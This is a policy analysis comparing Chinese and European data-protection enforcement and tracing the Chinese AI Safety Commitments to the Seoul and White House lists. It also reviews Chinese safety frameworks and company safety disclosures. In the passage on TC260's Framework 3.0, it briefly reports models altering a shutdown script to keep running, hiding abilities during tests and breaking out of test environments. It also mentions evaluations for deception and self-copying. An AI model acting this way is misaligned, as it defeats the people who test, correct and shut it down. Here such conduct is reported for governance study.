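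Article 26 of the PIPL allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, unless people separately consent to another use. In September 2026, almost five years after the law took effect, the CAC published a case against a property company in Chongqing. The company had installed more than ten devices at its premises to recognise customers and match them with the agencies it worked with, and had stored over 5,000 pieces of customers' facial data. The local regulator fined it for failing to inform the customers properly or get their separate consent. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case HexCode had seen that directly involves Article 26.

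Audits may eventually matter more than fines, because companies must do them even when no inspector is investigating. The PIPL requires companies to audit their own compliance regularly. Under CAC rules in force since May 2025, a company with data on more than 10 million people must do so at least every two years. Companies that handle children's data must audit their handling of it every year and report to the CAC, and Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* lists a deadline of 31 January. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* describes a draft rule that would let regulators force a large platform to accept a third-party audit after a major leak, repeated illegal data exports or a security incident affecting many users. But in ordinary cases a company can audit itself, so the quality of the audits will depend on whether anyone checks them.

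### What the courts have decided

Zhou Yancong, a customer of the online retailer Vipshop, sued the company to see the data it held on him. A Guangzhou appeal court ruled in his favour in 2022. A Chinese shopper can therefore use the right of access in Article 45 to get a copy of their file, at least if they are willing to go through a lawsuit and an appeal. Li and Chen regard the judgment as a good attempt to clarify what the right covers and when people can use it.

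The other well-known case began in 2019, when Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had started to require face scans for entry. He relied on contract and consumer law because the legislature had not yet passed the PIPL when the final judgment came in April 2021. The courts awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his biometric data, but rejected some of his other demands. They did not prohibit businesses in general from scanning customers' faces. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, nevertheless told readers that they could now "bravely say 'no' to facial recognition".

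Such rulings give other courts little guidance. China has no general system of binding precedent, so a judge in Chengdu can read Article 45 more narrowly than the court in Guangzhou did. The Supreme People's Court can publish selected judgments as examples, but these tend to be closely tied to the facts of the case. It can also settle a question nationally by issuing an interpretation, as it did on facial recognition. In the EU, any national court can refer a question about the GDPR to the Court of Justice, whose answer applies in every member state.

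Few privacy cases reach China's higher courts. Jia searched the national court database in August 2023 and found 165 entries that named the PIPL. Of these, 120 came from the lowest courts and three from provincial high courts. There were 83 criminal cases, 50 civil cases and one administrative case, meaning a suit against a government body. The database is incomplete, so these numbers are only a rough indication.

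Li and Chen also blame the CAC, which has the power to explain the law but has published little about individual rights. They think Chinese authorities prefer punishing misconduct to helping people make their own claims. The two approaches can work together, though. When a court in Zhejiang found that an estate agency had collected facial data without consent, it suggested that the local market regulator intervene. The regulator fined the agency and inspected similar businesses without warning.

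### Prosecutors and local government

Chinese prosecutors can bring cases in the public interest, including against government departments. This check on local authorities has no close equivalent in the GDPR. Prosecutors normally begin with a formal suggestion that the department follow the law, and can sue if it doesn't.

In the national prosecutors' first collection of privacy cases, more than half of the eleven were against government departments, and every department did what the prosecutors suggested. Most of the departments had failed to supervise someone else's handling of data. In Zhejiang, for instance, prosecutors told a market regulator to investigate two companies that had illegally obtained information on pregnant women from hospitals. Other departments had mishandled data themselves, as an agricultural bureau in Jiangxi did with farmers' bank details.

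Public interest cases on personal information rose from 147 in 2019 to 2,276 in 2021, and reached 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022. These totals include cases against companies and individuals, so they don't measure how often prosecutors confront the government. Prosecutors also chose the cases behind the perfect success rate.

The larger limitation is that prosecutors, who also answer to the Party, decide which cases to bring. Jia calls these lawsuits "controlled". A farmer whose bank number appears online can ask prosecutors for help but can't make them act. The published cases may embarrass a county office, but they don't threaten any central government policy.

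Regulators are also gentler with government offices than with their contractors. ChinaTechNews' *State-Linked Infrastructure Operators Penalized in Xinjiang Cybersecurity Crackdown* (2026) describes an employee of an outside IT company who connected from home to a government service centre, took more than 10,000 citizens' records and sold them. The authorities penalised the IT company for poor security and training, but summoned the head of the centre for a talk.

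Local officials face consequences, but usually through a conversation, a suggestion or internal discipline. In the Zhengzhou health code scandal, for example, the punishments came from the Party's disciplinary system, not a privacy regulator.

### The central party-state

In the summer of 2022, a hacker tested whether the PIPL binds the security apparatus by offering to sell what appeared to be a Shanghai police database with records on about a billion people. Journalists phoned some of the people in a published sample and confirmed that their details were genuine. The PIPL normally requires an organisation to tell people about such a leak, but Chinese officials never publicly acknowledged it, and censors removed discussion of it. By contrast, the CAC announced DiDi's fine that same summer and itemised the company's violations.

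The Shanghai police are a local body, though one close to the core of state power. There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone penalising a central ministry, the security services or the Party itself under the PIPL. Violations could have been corrected internally and in secret, but people can't rely on a right if they never learn that somebody violated it.

The law's wording makes such cases unlikely. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese authorities can interpret their powers broadly and justify facial recognition on grounds of "public security". Under Article 26, the same ground determines which cameras are allowed. The property company in Chongqing broke the article by using its cameras for marketing, but a police camera outside the company's door would normally comply.

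### What Chinese regulators treat as a risk

Politics alone could explain this record, but a recent theory also gives weight to what Chinese institutions have learned to regard as dangerous. *Same text, different meaning* (Ding et al., 2025, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*) uses the idea of a focal point, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced to explain how people coordinate without talking. Two strangers who have to meet in New York but can't contact each other may both go to Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to think of it.

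Both the PIPL and the GDPR require organisations to take more care when the risk to people is higher, but "risk" is a vague term, and courts, regulators and companies have to settle on what it covers. Ding and colleagues argue that in China they settle on ideas that earlier laws, court practice and public worries had already made prominent. They identify three of these: the participation of large numbers of people, economic loss, and threats from third parties. Chinese and German officials could therefore investigate different things under nearly identical wording.

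The security assessment for data exports depends largely on how many people's data a company sends abroad. The PIPL also bans unreasonable price discrimination by algorithms, in response to complaints about practices such as ride-hailing apps matching owners of expensive phones with expensive rides. The GDPR's article on automated decisions covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and has no specific rule on prices.

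Most of the criminal cases involve threats from third parties. In August 2026 the police ministry published ten cases, mostly about gangs that harvested and traded personal data. One gang paid people to register online shopping accounts and business licences in their own names, then sold the credentials to money launderers. Xinhua reports that the police solved more than 40,000 personal information cases between 2020 and 2024, so much of Chinese enforcement takes place outside the PIPL's system of fines.

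Ding and colleagues conclude that Chinese enforcement can look performative to outsiders because it follows a local logic. On this view, a European who sees the police pursuing fraudsters while nobody explains the right of access may mistake different priorities for a lack of interest in privacy.

The theory does not fully explain the app campaigns. Every year, inspectors pursue apps that lack a button for deleting an account, although this fault involves no obvious third party and seldom costs anybody money. The number of users is at best a weak explanation, because almost any popular app has many users and the GDPR also treats large-scale processing as a reason for extra care. The theory also fits the safari park case poorly, since Guo objected to the face scan itself and the money at stake was trivial. Jia's account, in which the state responds to public anger, explains both the campaigns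 and the safari park case better.

The three focal points also don't explain why officials ignore some risks that fit all of them. The Shanghai police leak affected an enormous number of people, exposed them to fraud and involved a hostile outsider. By the theory's criteria, it should have produced one of the strongest responses on record, but the authorities said nothing.

### How the GDPR is enforced

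It is fairer to compare China's enforcement record with European practice than with the GDPR's text, because Europe's record also falls short of that text. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which files many complaints itself, calculated that about 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In China's 2026 campaign, officials penalised roughly one app for every ten they told to make changes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the European one includes complaints that turned out to be unfounded, while Chinese inspectors had already found fault with the apps. Still, penalties are also rare under the GDPR, so their rarity in China isn't enough to show that its privacy law is a façade.

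European regulators impose large fines more often than Chinese regulators. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly for transferring data to China. Finland's authority fined the ride-hailing company Yango €100 million in 2026, according to the journal that published Luo's review. In China, Ctrip paid less than €1.5 million for its illegal data exports.

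These fines can take a long time. The dispute behind Meta's began with a complaint in 2013. The CAC, by comparison, finished its DiDi case in about a year. The Irish authority didn't want to fine Meta at all, but its European counterparts overruled it. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so this authority leads many of the most important cases.

The Chinese process is faster but gets less outside scrutiny. European authorities normally publish their reasons for a major fine, and companies can challenge it in courts independent of the regulator, as Meta and TikTok have done. The CAC kept its full decision on DiDi secret, and DiDi accepted the penalty the same day.

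Europe's treatment of public bodies is also uneven. German law exempts most of them from fines, but the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters, many of whom didn't know they were on it. Chinese regulators can't fine a tax bureau under the PIPL.

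## What the Chinese AI Safety Commitments took from Seoul

Comparing the Chinese AI Safety Commitments with the Seoul Commitments gives less evidence than comparing the PIPL with the GDPR. The Chinese document is about a page of general promises, with few of the unusual conditions and exceptions that helped identify the PIPL's European clauses. Still, it is fairly clear that the Chinese companies promised most of what the Seoul signatories had called ordinary good practice, but almost nothing from Seoul's system of red lines, the levels of risk at which a developer promises to stop or add safeguards.

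### An older list inside the Seoul text

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published has two parts. An opening paragraph lists eight "current best practices":

1. red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find out how it fails
2. sharing information
3. protecting unreleased models from theft
4. rewarding outsiders who report flaws
5. helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound
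6. reporting what models can and can't do
7. researching risks to society
8. using AI on the world's greatest challenges

The second part has eight numbered commitments, mainly about severe risks. It contains the red lines, along with promises on accountability and transparency.

The list of best practices is older than the Seoul summit. In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and the Seoul paragraph repeats them in the same order and mostly in the same words. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, began its account of the White House list with "internal and external red teaming". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, places Seoul in a series of voluntary guidelines that also includes those of the G7 and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.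 So when a Chinese clause matches one of the best practices, its drafters may have found it in the Seoul text, the White House list, or a company policy based on either.

### Clause by clause

The order of the Chinese commitments is good evidence of borrowing. After a first commitment on internal organisation, they cover testing, security, transparency, research and society's challenges. The Seoul paragraph lists the same five subjects in the same order, with three others interspersed.

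The Chinese companies promise to red-team their models before releasing or updating them. The 2025 version of the commitments uses the term *hongdui ceshi*, literally "red-team testing". In Chinese military exercises the mock enemy is usually the blue team, so the term probably came from abroad. But Chinese AI researchers were already using it by 2024, so its appearance in the commitments doesn't show that the companies took it from Seoul.

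The promises also differ in content. Seoul signatories promise to use internal and external testers to look for "severe and novel threats". The China AI Industry Alliance text mentions neither outside testers nor severe threats. For large models, it prioritises testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Such tests should catch a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but a model that helps somebody make a pathogen could pass them.

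**Transparency** is the closest match in wording. Seoul signatories report their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The Chinese companies promise information about "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations", which leaves out only the inappropriate uses. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services are a partial forerunner, since they require providers to disclose the users, occasions and purposes that their services suit. Those rules could explain the "applicable fields" but not the promise to disclose limitations.

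Seoul signatories also promise to share details with their home governments when they can't publish them, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. The Chinese commitments include neither promise. The missing promise about governments may not matter much, because many Chinese providers must already pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC.

**Internal organisation.** Seoul signatories agree to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Each Chinese signatory makes a more concrete promise to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and set up a specialist team. This promise more likely comes from Chinese law than from Seoul. Article 27 of the Data Security Law uses very similar Chinese wording to require companies that handle important data to name a person and a body responsible for its security.

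Both groups promise to research "frontier" risks, but the Seoul text uses the word for the most capable general-purpose models, while the Chinese text uses it for new applications, such as robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Chinese promise therefore covers a warehouse robot running a modest model, which the Seoul promise does not. The Chinese clause also mentions bias and discrimination, which were in the White House's research commitment but not in Seoul's shorter version.

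The Seoul list and the Chinese text both end with a promise to use AI to help with humanity's problems. This is an odd item to find in two sets of safety commitments, because it isn't a safety measure. The Chinese companies promise to help with the most pressing challenges "faced by society", which is slightly closer to "society's greatest challenges" in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) than to "the world's greatest challenges" in the Seoul list. The translation could account for so small a difference.

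The ratings below use the same tests as the earlier comparison of the PIPL with the GDPR. They cover borrowing from the international list in general, because the wording is seldom enough to tell whether a commitment came from Seoul or Washington.

| Subject | Chinese commitment | Main evidence | Case for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal organisation | I | Close forerunners in Chinese data law | Weak |
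| Red-teaming | II | Foreign term, but already common in China | Moderate |
| Data and infrastructure security | III, IV | Mostly Chinese content in the international order | Weak |
| Transparency | V | Same topics; only a partial Chinese forerunner | Fairly strong |
| Research on risks | VI | Same position in the list; different meaning of "frontier" | Moderate |
| Society's challenges | VI | Unusual item in the same final position | Strong |

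### Singer's argument for Seoul

Singer argues that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. He finds similar promises and "sometimes identical language" in the two texts. He also sees the organisers' approach to Chinese companies before the summit as a sign that low attendance didn't necessarily mean low interest.

Singer's third argument is that China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in the Party's own vocabulary, since an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. In 2023 China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first AI summit. The opening of the AI commitments fits this pattern well, because its promise to use "high-level" safety to support "high-quality development" is standard Party language.

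The dates are also consistent with borrowing from Seoul, since the Chinese companies signed seven months later. At least one of the 17, Zhipu, already knew the Seoul text because it had signed it.

Some of Singer's evidence is weaker than it looks. The organisers approached companies, but CAICT led the Chinese initiative, and a company's invitation doesn't show what CAICT's drafters had read. The identical wording is in English, and a translator familiar with the Seoul commitments could have made the texts more alike. This is a fairly small concern because CAICT published the 2025 version in both languages, and its English is almost the same. Singer also writes that both groups promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul group does.

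Better evidence of what CAICT knew comes from *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. It dates the signing to 24 December 2024 and reports that CAICT then asked the companies for details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March, and encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk. In doing so, CAICT referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are both built around capability thresholds. So within about three months of publishing commitments without red lines, CAICT knew how leading American companies used them, and it very probably knew before.

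### The Chinese ancestors

On a rival account, the commitments come mainly from earlier Chinese pledges and rules. Singer himself provides some of the evidence for this. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials in the same industry alliance made recommendations and wrote a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. These later became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this view, the 2024 commitments are the next pledge in the series, and regulation may follow.

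Chinese rules also account for much of the content. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to improve the accuracy of their training data, and the third commitment promises accurate and reliable training data. Three months before the companies signed, the Chinese standards committee TC260 had published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credits the framework with substantial treatment of frontier risks, so the drafters could have drawn on a domestic source for those as well.

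The domestic account explains the format of the commitments and the clauses on organisation, data and infrastructure. It does not easily explain the order of the subjects or the closing promise about society's challenges. The commitments probably draw on both foreign and domestic sources, with the list of subjects taken from abroad and the details filled in from Chinese security law.

### The missing red lines

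The largest difference is in what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. Seoul signatories agree to work through several steps:

- **Set thresholds.** The company defines the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it adds adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose the threshold and gives specific examples.
- **Monitor.** It checks whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close to one.
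- **Mitigate.** It explains how its safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
- **Stop.** If safeguards can't do this, it doesn't develop or deploy the model at all.

The nearest Chinese counterpart is a promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to set out how the company will identify and mitigate risks. The Chinese word for "baseline" can mean a minimum standard, and the phrase translated as "realistic" is closer to "suited to actual needs". The commitments don't require the company to publish its baseline or to take any action if a risk crosses it.

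Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps in making a nerve agent. A company that signed the Seoul commitments should already have decided whether this risk is intolerable. If it is, and the company can't fix the problem, it has promised not to release the model. A company that signed only the Chinese commitments would follow its internal process and could release the model once its managers were satisfied, without breaking any specific promise.

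Seoul's system is also less strict than it sounds, because the companies choose their own thresholds. A careless company could set them so high that no model ever reached them. Publishing the thresholds at least lets outsiders criticise them.

### What the Chinese drafters added

The Chinese commitments are more detailed on ordinary security. The companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. They promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to customers' files, and stop models from revealing those files. They also promise to run regular penetration tests, or simulated break-ins, on their hardware and software, and to prepare emergency procedures that include assigning responsibility and making improvements afterwards. Most of these measures would be familiar to anyone who had worked under China's Cybersecurity Law.

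Seoul's security clause instead protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The Chinese text doesn't mention weights. Many Chinese developers publish theirs anyway, but so did Meta and the French company Mistral, which both signed the Seoul commitments.

The Chinese commitments also add a promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which Singer connects with the strong competitive position of Chinese open models. The promise is vague, but it covers a gap in the Seoul text. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, the company that released it can't switch it off as it could on its own servers.

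The Chinese commitments do not cover marking AI-generated images and sound, which is one of Seoul's best practices. A voluntary promise to do so would have added little, because Chinese law had required labels on many kinds of synthetic content since January 2023.

### Why the red lines are missing

Singer's explanation is economic. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and after cracking down on technology companies, the government is trying to show that it won't overregulate the industry. Red lines could look too restrictive at such a time. A Carnegie Endowment research paper (2025) supports the general picture. It describes how China gave AI-led growth increasing priority after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, while also beginning to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

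The economic explanation is plausible but incomplete. A red line barely restricts a developer until its models get near it, and the American companies that accepted red lines in Seoul also wanted growth. The difference may be that each company in Seoul spoke for itself, while in China a ministry's think tank organised the promises, so a strict clause could have looked like a change in government policy.

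A rival explanation is that Chinese institutions worry about different risks. In a November 2025 report, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave loss of control over advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. It also observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Drafters who thought this way might have left out the red lines because they didn't consider them urgent.

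This explanation fits loss of control better than misuse. CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models, published with the same report, rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. A threshold for help with cyberattacks would have addressed a danger CAICT had already measured. The report also came out 11 months after the commitments, so it is only indirect evidence of what their drafters thought.

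A third reason may be that the state prefers to make such decisions itself. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. If stopping a model is the government's job, a company's promise to stop matters less. But Zhou was proposing a new power, and acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general AI law is needed. Seoul's system would also have left room for the state, since it provides for home governments to help define the thresholds.

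The list of signatories suggests a more mundane reason why the commitments cover data and infrastructure security but not catastrophic capabilities. It includes developers of leading language models, but also Megvii, known for facial recognition, and China Telecom's AI arm. All of the signatories have data and servers to protect, but a clause about catastrophic capabilities would have been irrelevant to several of them.

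### The version of July 2025

CAICT and its partners could have added red lines when they reissued the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but they kept the first five commitments almost unchanged, including the phrase about risk baselines. In the new seventh commitment, signatories promise to take part in international dialogue and share their experience in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. This adds a version of "information sharing", one of the Seoul best practices missing from the 2024 text. The same clause covers public education and training to narrow the global gap in access to AI.

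The sixth commitment, which gained the new language on misuse, changed the most. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the result as slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, which is right for misuse. But the new version is weaker on losing control of AI, because the drafters removed the passage about bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the only place where the 2024 commitments had touched on that subject.

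The Chinese and English versions also have slightly different audiences. In the Chinese preface, self-discipline is key to gaining the trust of society, while in the English one it is a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community". The drafters were clearly writing partly for foreign readers, so they had a reason to use familiar international language.

AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the first version, was absent from the second round.

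### A Chinese framework with thresholds

During the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. It uses the kind of threshold that the industry commitments lack. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If it crosses a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, its development or deployment should be suspended.

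The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against this framework and published the results. They tested for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as for strategic deception and models copying themselves. None of the models crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow ones. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw its work as converging with American and British practice. The laboratory was therefore borrowing too, much more openly than CAICT.

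Shanghai AI Laboratory was also one of the partners that released the reissued commitments with CAICT, so in the same week it put its name to one document with red lines and another without them. CnAISDA, the network behind the reissue, had called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic risks. The omission therefore can't be due to ignorance of such limits or to a general ban on the idea in Chinese policy circles.

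The contrast fits Singer's economic explanation fairly well. A research institute loses little if it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, while Alibaba or Tencent could lose a product. The contrast is harder to reconcile with the idea that Chinese institutions don't take severe risks seriously, though one laboratory's view may be unusual. The laboratory could also be making it easier for others to follow. Concordia AI has continued to use thresholds in its own monitoring, and in August 2026 it reported in a headline in its *AI Safety in China* that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

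### The agent pacts of 2026

Two Chinese pledges that appeared in 2026, both about AI agents, have no obvious Western source. They give some idea of what the 2024 commitments might have looked like without Seoul.

TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the China Internet Association released a pact in July on protecting personal information when people use AI agents. Baidu was among the companies involved. An agent that books a trip may need to read its user's messages, calendar and payment details, which makes agents an obvious subject for China's data rules. The pact's legal setting differs from that of the AI safety commitments because the PIPL already binds the companies, whatever they promise.

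The second pact came out on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. CAICT and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu launched it, making 20 founding organisations in all. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures:

- systems for establishing trust in agents
- shared infrastructure for connecting them
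- compatibility between different developers' agents
- security against attack
- internal governance
- protection of users' rights
- wider use of agents in industry
- broad access to the technology

凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), relaying CAICT's announcement, presents the pact as a way to carry out a Chinese government policy on agents, which called for stronger industry self-discipline. The China Federation of Internet Societies, which the CAC supervises, organised the drafting. The founders promise to lead by example and accept supervision by industry bodies and the public.

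According to extracts in *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026), from the financial news outlet 第一财经, developers will work on ways to build rules into agents and test their compliance, so that agents obey the law and respect public order and morals. The companies reject using agents for "algorithmic exploitation" or for illegal and semi-legal business. They also promise to share basic technology openly and make it easier for other countries to run agents locally.

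Much of this resembles the parts of the 2024 commitments that probably had Chinese sources: security, protection of users, and safety in the service of development. The eight headings do not cover reporting a model's limitations, researching its risks or solving society's greatest problems, which were the subjects with better evidence of foreign origin. This supports the view that the 2024 drafters took those subjects from abroad. The comparison is rough because agents involve different issues from models and the pact came two years later.

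### The state's own safety framework

Alongside these voluntary promises, China has a general guide to AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which is closer to the CAC and has published a new version every September since 2024.

Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) reports that the new version discusses open-source models, employment and catastrophic risks in more depth. It also notes a recommendation to establish an AI safety assessment system, but cautions that the science of measuring such risks is still immature in China and elsewhere.

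Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance. Version 3.0 is much more direct about loss of control than the industry commitments are. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that humans could become unable to predict or control its speed and direction. It describes reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Its principles include keeping AI under human control and developing shared international rules for catastrophic risks.

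CAICT's low ranking of these dangers in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to official opinion a year later. If the red lines were missing only because loss of control seemed remote, the next version of the industry commitments should be more likely to include them. But the change in opinion may make little difference if companies and officials mainly feared the economic cost, and the framework still calls promoting innovation its "first priority".

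TC260 also lists a risk that Western companies wouldn't normally put in a safety pledge: foreign export controls, which can cut off supplies of chips and software. They appear alongside hallucinations and data poisoning. TC260 grades risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it, and on what scale. The PIPL's data export rules also take scale into account.

Chinese discussions of the framework do use the phrase "red lines", but with a different meaning. In a broadcast interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer applies it to prohibited ways of downloading and using open-source models. Such a ban restricts what users do with a model, whereas Seoul's thresholds bind the developer and concern what the model can do.

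TC260's framework isn't mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to influence companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee AI products. The industry commitments have no comparable link to a regulator that can punish companies, so a company with a limited safety budget may give the framework priority over the commitments it signed.

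## How far Chinese developers act on their safety commitments

Leading Chinese AI developers publish very little about the safety of their models. They do more safety work than they publish, but much of what outsiders can identify concerns content rules, data security and factual errors. There is little public evidence that the companies themselves test for the severe dangers that the Seoul red lines cover. The American companies that signed the Seoul commitments publish far more, although several have since weakened their strictest promises.

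### Safety results published with new models

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

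The total averages about 95 models per company in under six years, so it very probably includes many minor versions. Developers often release a model in several sizes, with separate versions for coding or images. If a company released ten versions together and published test results only for the largest, the other nine could count as having none. China Economic Review doesn't report how SemiAnalysis counted such versions. Counting only each company's main models might give a noticeably higher percentage.

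The figure also doesn't measure broken commitments, because many of the 857 models came out before the Chinese companies signed theirs in December 2024, and those commitments don't require them to publish test results. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese models, so its figures don't show how much better Western companies would do on the same test.

Minor versions can't explain everything, because the companies' best models have the same gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed nine companies' flagship models for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published tests of whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons. It found none from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or the French company Mistral. The results for cyberattacks were almost the same. Z.ai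 had published its model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute didn't regard this as risk assessment.

### Grades for Chinese and Western companies

For the same index, the institute asked seven outside experts to grade the companies from A to F. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. The experts graded the areas they knew about and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades in each area and then averaged the six area grades.

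| Company | Based in | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK (US-owned) | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
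| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The text of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score is just below the cutoff for that grade.

No Chinese company came close to the top three, and DeepSeek failed. But xAI and Mistral also failed, and both scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai and Alibaba also beat Meta on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, user privacy and the handling of real incidents. They did worst in areas that depend more on what a company publishes about its own procedures.

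An F for risk assessment could therefore mean that a company doesn't test for severe risks or that it tests and keeps the results private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through the final safety evaluations, so some evaluations apparently took place. But the institute found no details of what they covered.

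The index's design may also put Chinese companies at a slight disadvantage. Its indicators of voluntary cooperation include the Seoul Commitments, an EU code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, but not the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Six of the seven experts work outside China. The institute tried to compensate by giving all seven a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. The experts gave companies some credit for signing safety commitments, though one dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

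The experts did find evidence that Z.ai and Alibaba had kept one of the Chinese promises, to set up a specialist safety team, and raised both companies' grades slightly for it. Alibaba has one team for its Qwen models and another for security across the company. We don't know whether either company's teams can delay a product, since neither has published a safety framework or governance structure. The institute concluded that their ratings were due more to Chinese regulation than to independent leadership on safety.

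### Tests by Chinese institutions

CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the Chinese commitments, also tests models. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part. The political scientist Jeff Ding follows the benchmark in his newsletter, ChinAI.

Jeff Ding reports in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the first version of CAICT's benchmark covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to Western worries about AI systems that seek power or turn against people. An update in May 2025 covered only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as facts, and Ding took this as a sign that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. All 15 models in CAICT's published hallucination results had rates above 10%.

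He later withdrew that claim in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed CAICT's July 2025 tests of coding models, which rated two models as high risk. The tested models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all of which had signed the Chinese commitments seven months earlier. The correction shows that CAICT kept testing for misuse as well as mistakes, but not that it still asks models about power.

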